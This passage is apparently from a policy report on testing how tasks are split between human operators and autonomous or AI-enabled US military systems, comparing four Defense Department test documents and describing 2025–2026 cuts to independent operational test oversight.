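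A separate part of the programme is more useful for allocation. Researchers put pilots in a jet trainer, gave them a battle-management task on a screen and recorded how often they looked up to check what the aircraft was doing. This measures how much attention monitoring takes from a person's other work. A team could do the same at the base by using an eye tracker to compare how often operators look at the labels in their first and tenth weeks.

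### What the official documents demand

Test teams in the United States have four main documents to work from. These overlap considerably but differ in force and scope.

| Document | Force | What testers should establish about the allocation | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO framework, April 2024 | Guidance | People and automation can complete their tasks and trade them, and a supervisor can keep up with the machine | Covers human-systems integration; companion frameworks cover models and operational testing |
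| Department of Defense manual, December 2024 | Binding on operational testers | Users can predict the system, recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm | Excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI |
| Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems, February 2025 | Guidance for developmental testers | The design fits the way a unit will use it, and users' trust matches the system's reliability | Doesn't focus on software that follows hand-written rules |
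| Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems, September 2025 | Guidance for developmental testers | Authority, responsibility and handoffs have clear requirements that a team can test | Excludes decision aids that don't act physically, and automation of tasks in human-operated systems |

The manual has the most authority and comes closest to testing intervention, because it covers whether the user can both notice a problem and prevent its result. The guidebook on autonomous systems has the most practical advice, but it is explicitly not a directive. A contractor who ignores it breaks no rule unless the program has written the same requirements into the contract, which is a good reason to involve testers before the contract is signed.

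The documents don't clearly cover every system. The chatbot in the Chinese ship case is generative AI, so the manual's procedures don't apply. Software that only recommends targets falls outside the guidebook on autonomous systems, however quickly people approve its recommendations. The guidebook seems to cover the base's gun because it acts physically, but a developer could argue that the gun merely automates tasks in a system that a person operates. Testers should settle that question early, because the answer determines which advice the program accepts.

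None of the four gives the base a number for how many errors its operator may miss. One reason is that measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are still immature, as the Department of Defense admits. The department says existing measures rely on single-use test cases that don't treat people and machines as partners, and that reaction time and accuracy may not capture how someone performs in a complicated, changing situation. Testers also have few experienced operators of autonomous systems, and no past battles, to learn from. Even the methods the department recommends assume that people respond fairly predictably, which they may not do under stress.

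The department suggests borrowing the standards that human operators already have to meet. For example, if a gun crew must identify 95 per cent of practice targets to qualify, a program could require the operator and software together to do at least as well. This is a sensible start for identification but helps less with supervision, because earlier crews never had to watch a machine for eight hours and intervene once. The department's tools for applying such standards were also still in development when it published the guidebook.

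### Fewer people to check the tests

People need time and independence to apply these documents. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each have an agency that runs operational tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office in the Pentagon, oversees their work, approves the test plans of the most important programs and reports to Congress. The office also issued the manual, and the Department of Defense lets the director approve exceptions for programs the office oversees.

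In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Critics in Congress, including Senator Jack Reed, argued that the cuts would weaken independent oversight and let faulty equipment reach the troops.

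The order left the services' test agencies in place and did not change what the manual requires. The department's argument has some merit, since a second review adds delay, and a unit without a working counter-drone gun is also in danger. But an overstretched reviewer can easily miss allocation faults. A reviewer needs time and some knowledge of human factors to notice that a plan measures the software's workload but not the operator's. Many of the people who could do this analysis were contractors.

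In August 2025, the department also made the CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose staff wrote both developmental guidebooks. The aim was to bring AI from the laboratory to units faster. The change could help reconcile the documents' different uses of words such as "autonomy". It also puts the offices that wrote three of the four documents under an official whose main job is to develop new technology, which makes the independence of operational testing more important.

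Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 went further. It called for the newest commercial AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release, named testing and certification among the obstacles to speed, and set up a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Its stated reason was that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. Federal law still requires operational testing before a major program goes into full production. But the detailed requirements about users' ability to predict and correct a system come from department policy, so the board might be able to waive them.

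The 30-day target applies to commercial models, not to the software in a gun. If a similar deadline applied at the base, the team could still fit in 30 hours of console trials and perhaps a week with an ordinary crew, but it could not watch operators long enough to see their attention fade or their habits change over several months. It would have to observe this after the unit had begun to rely on the gun, and the program would need to fund the observers before the first update arrived.
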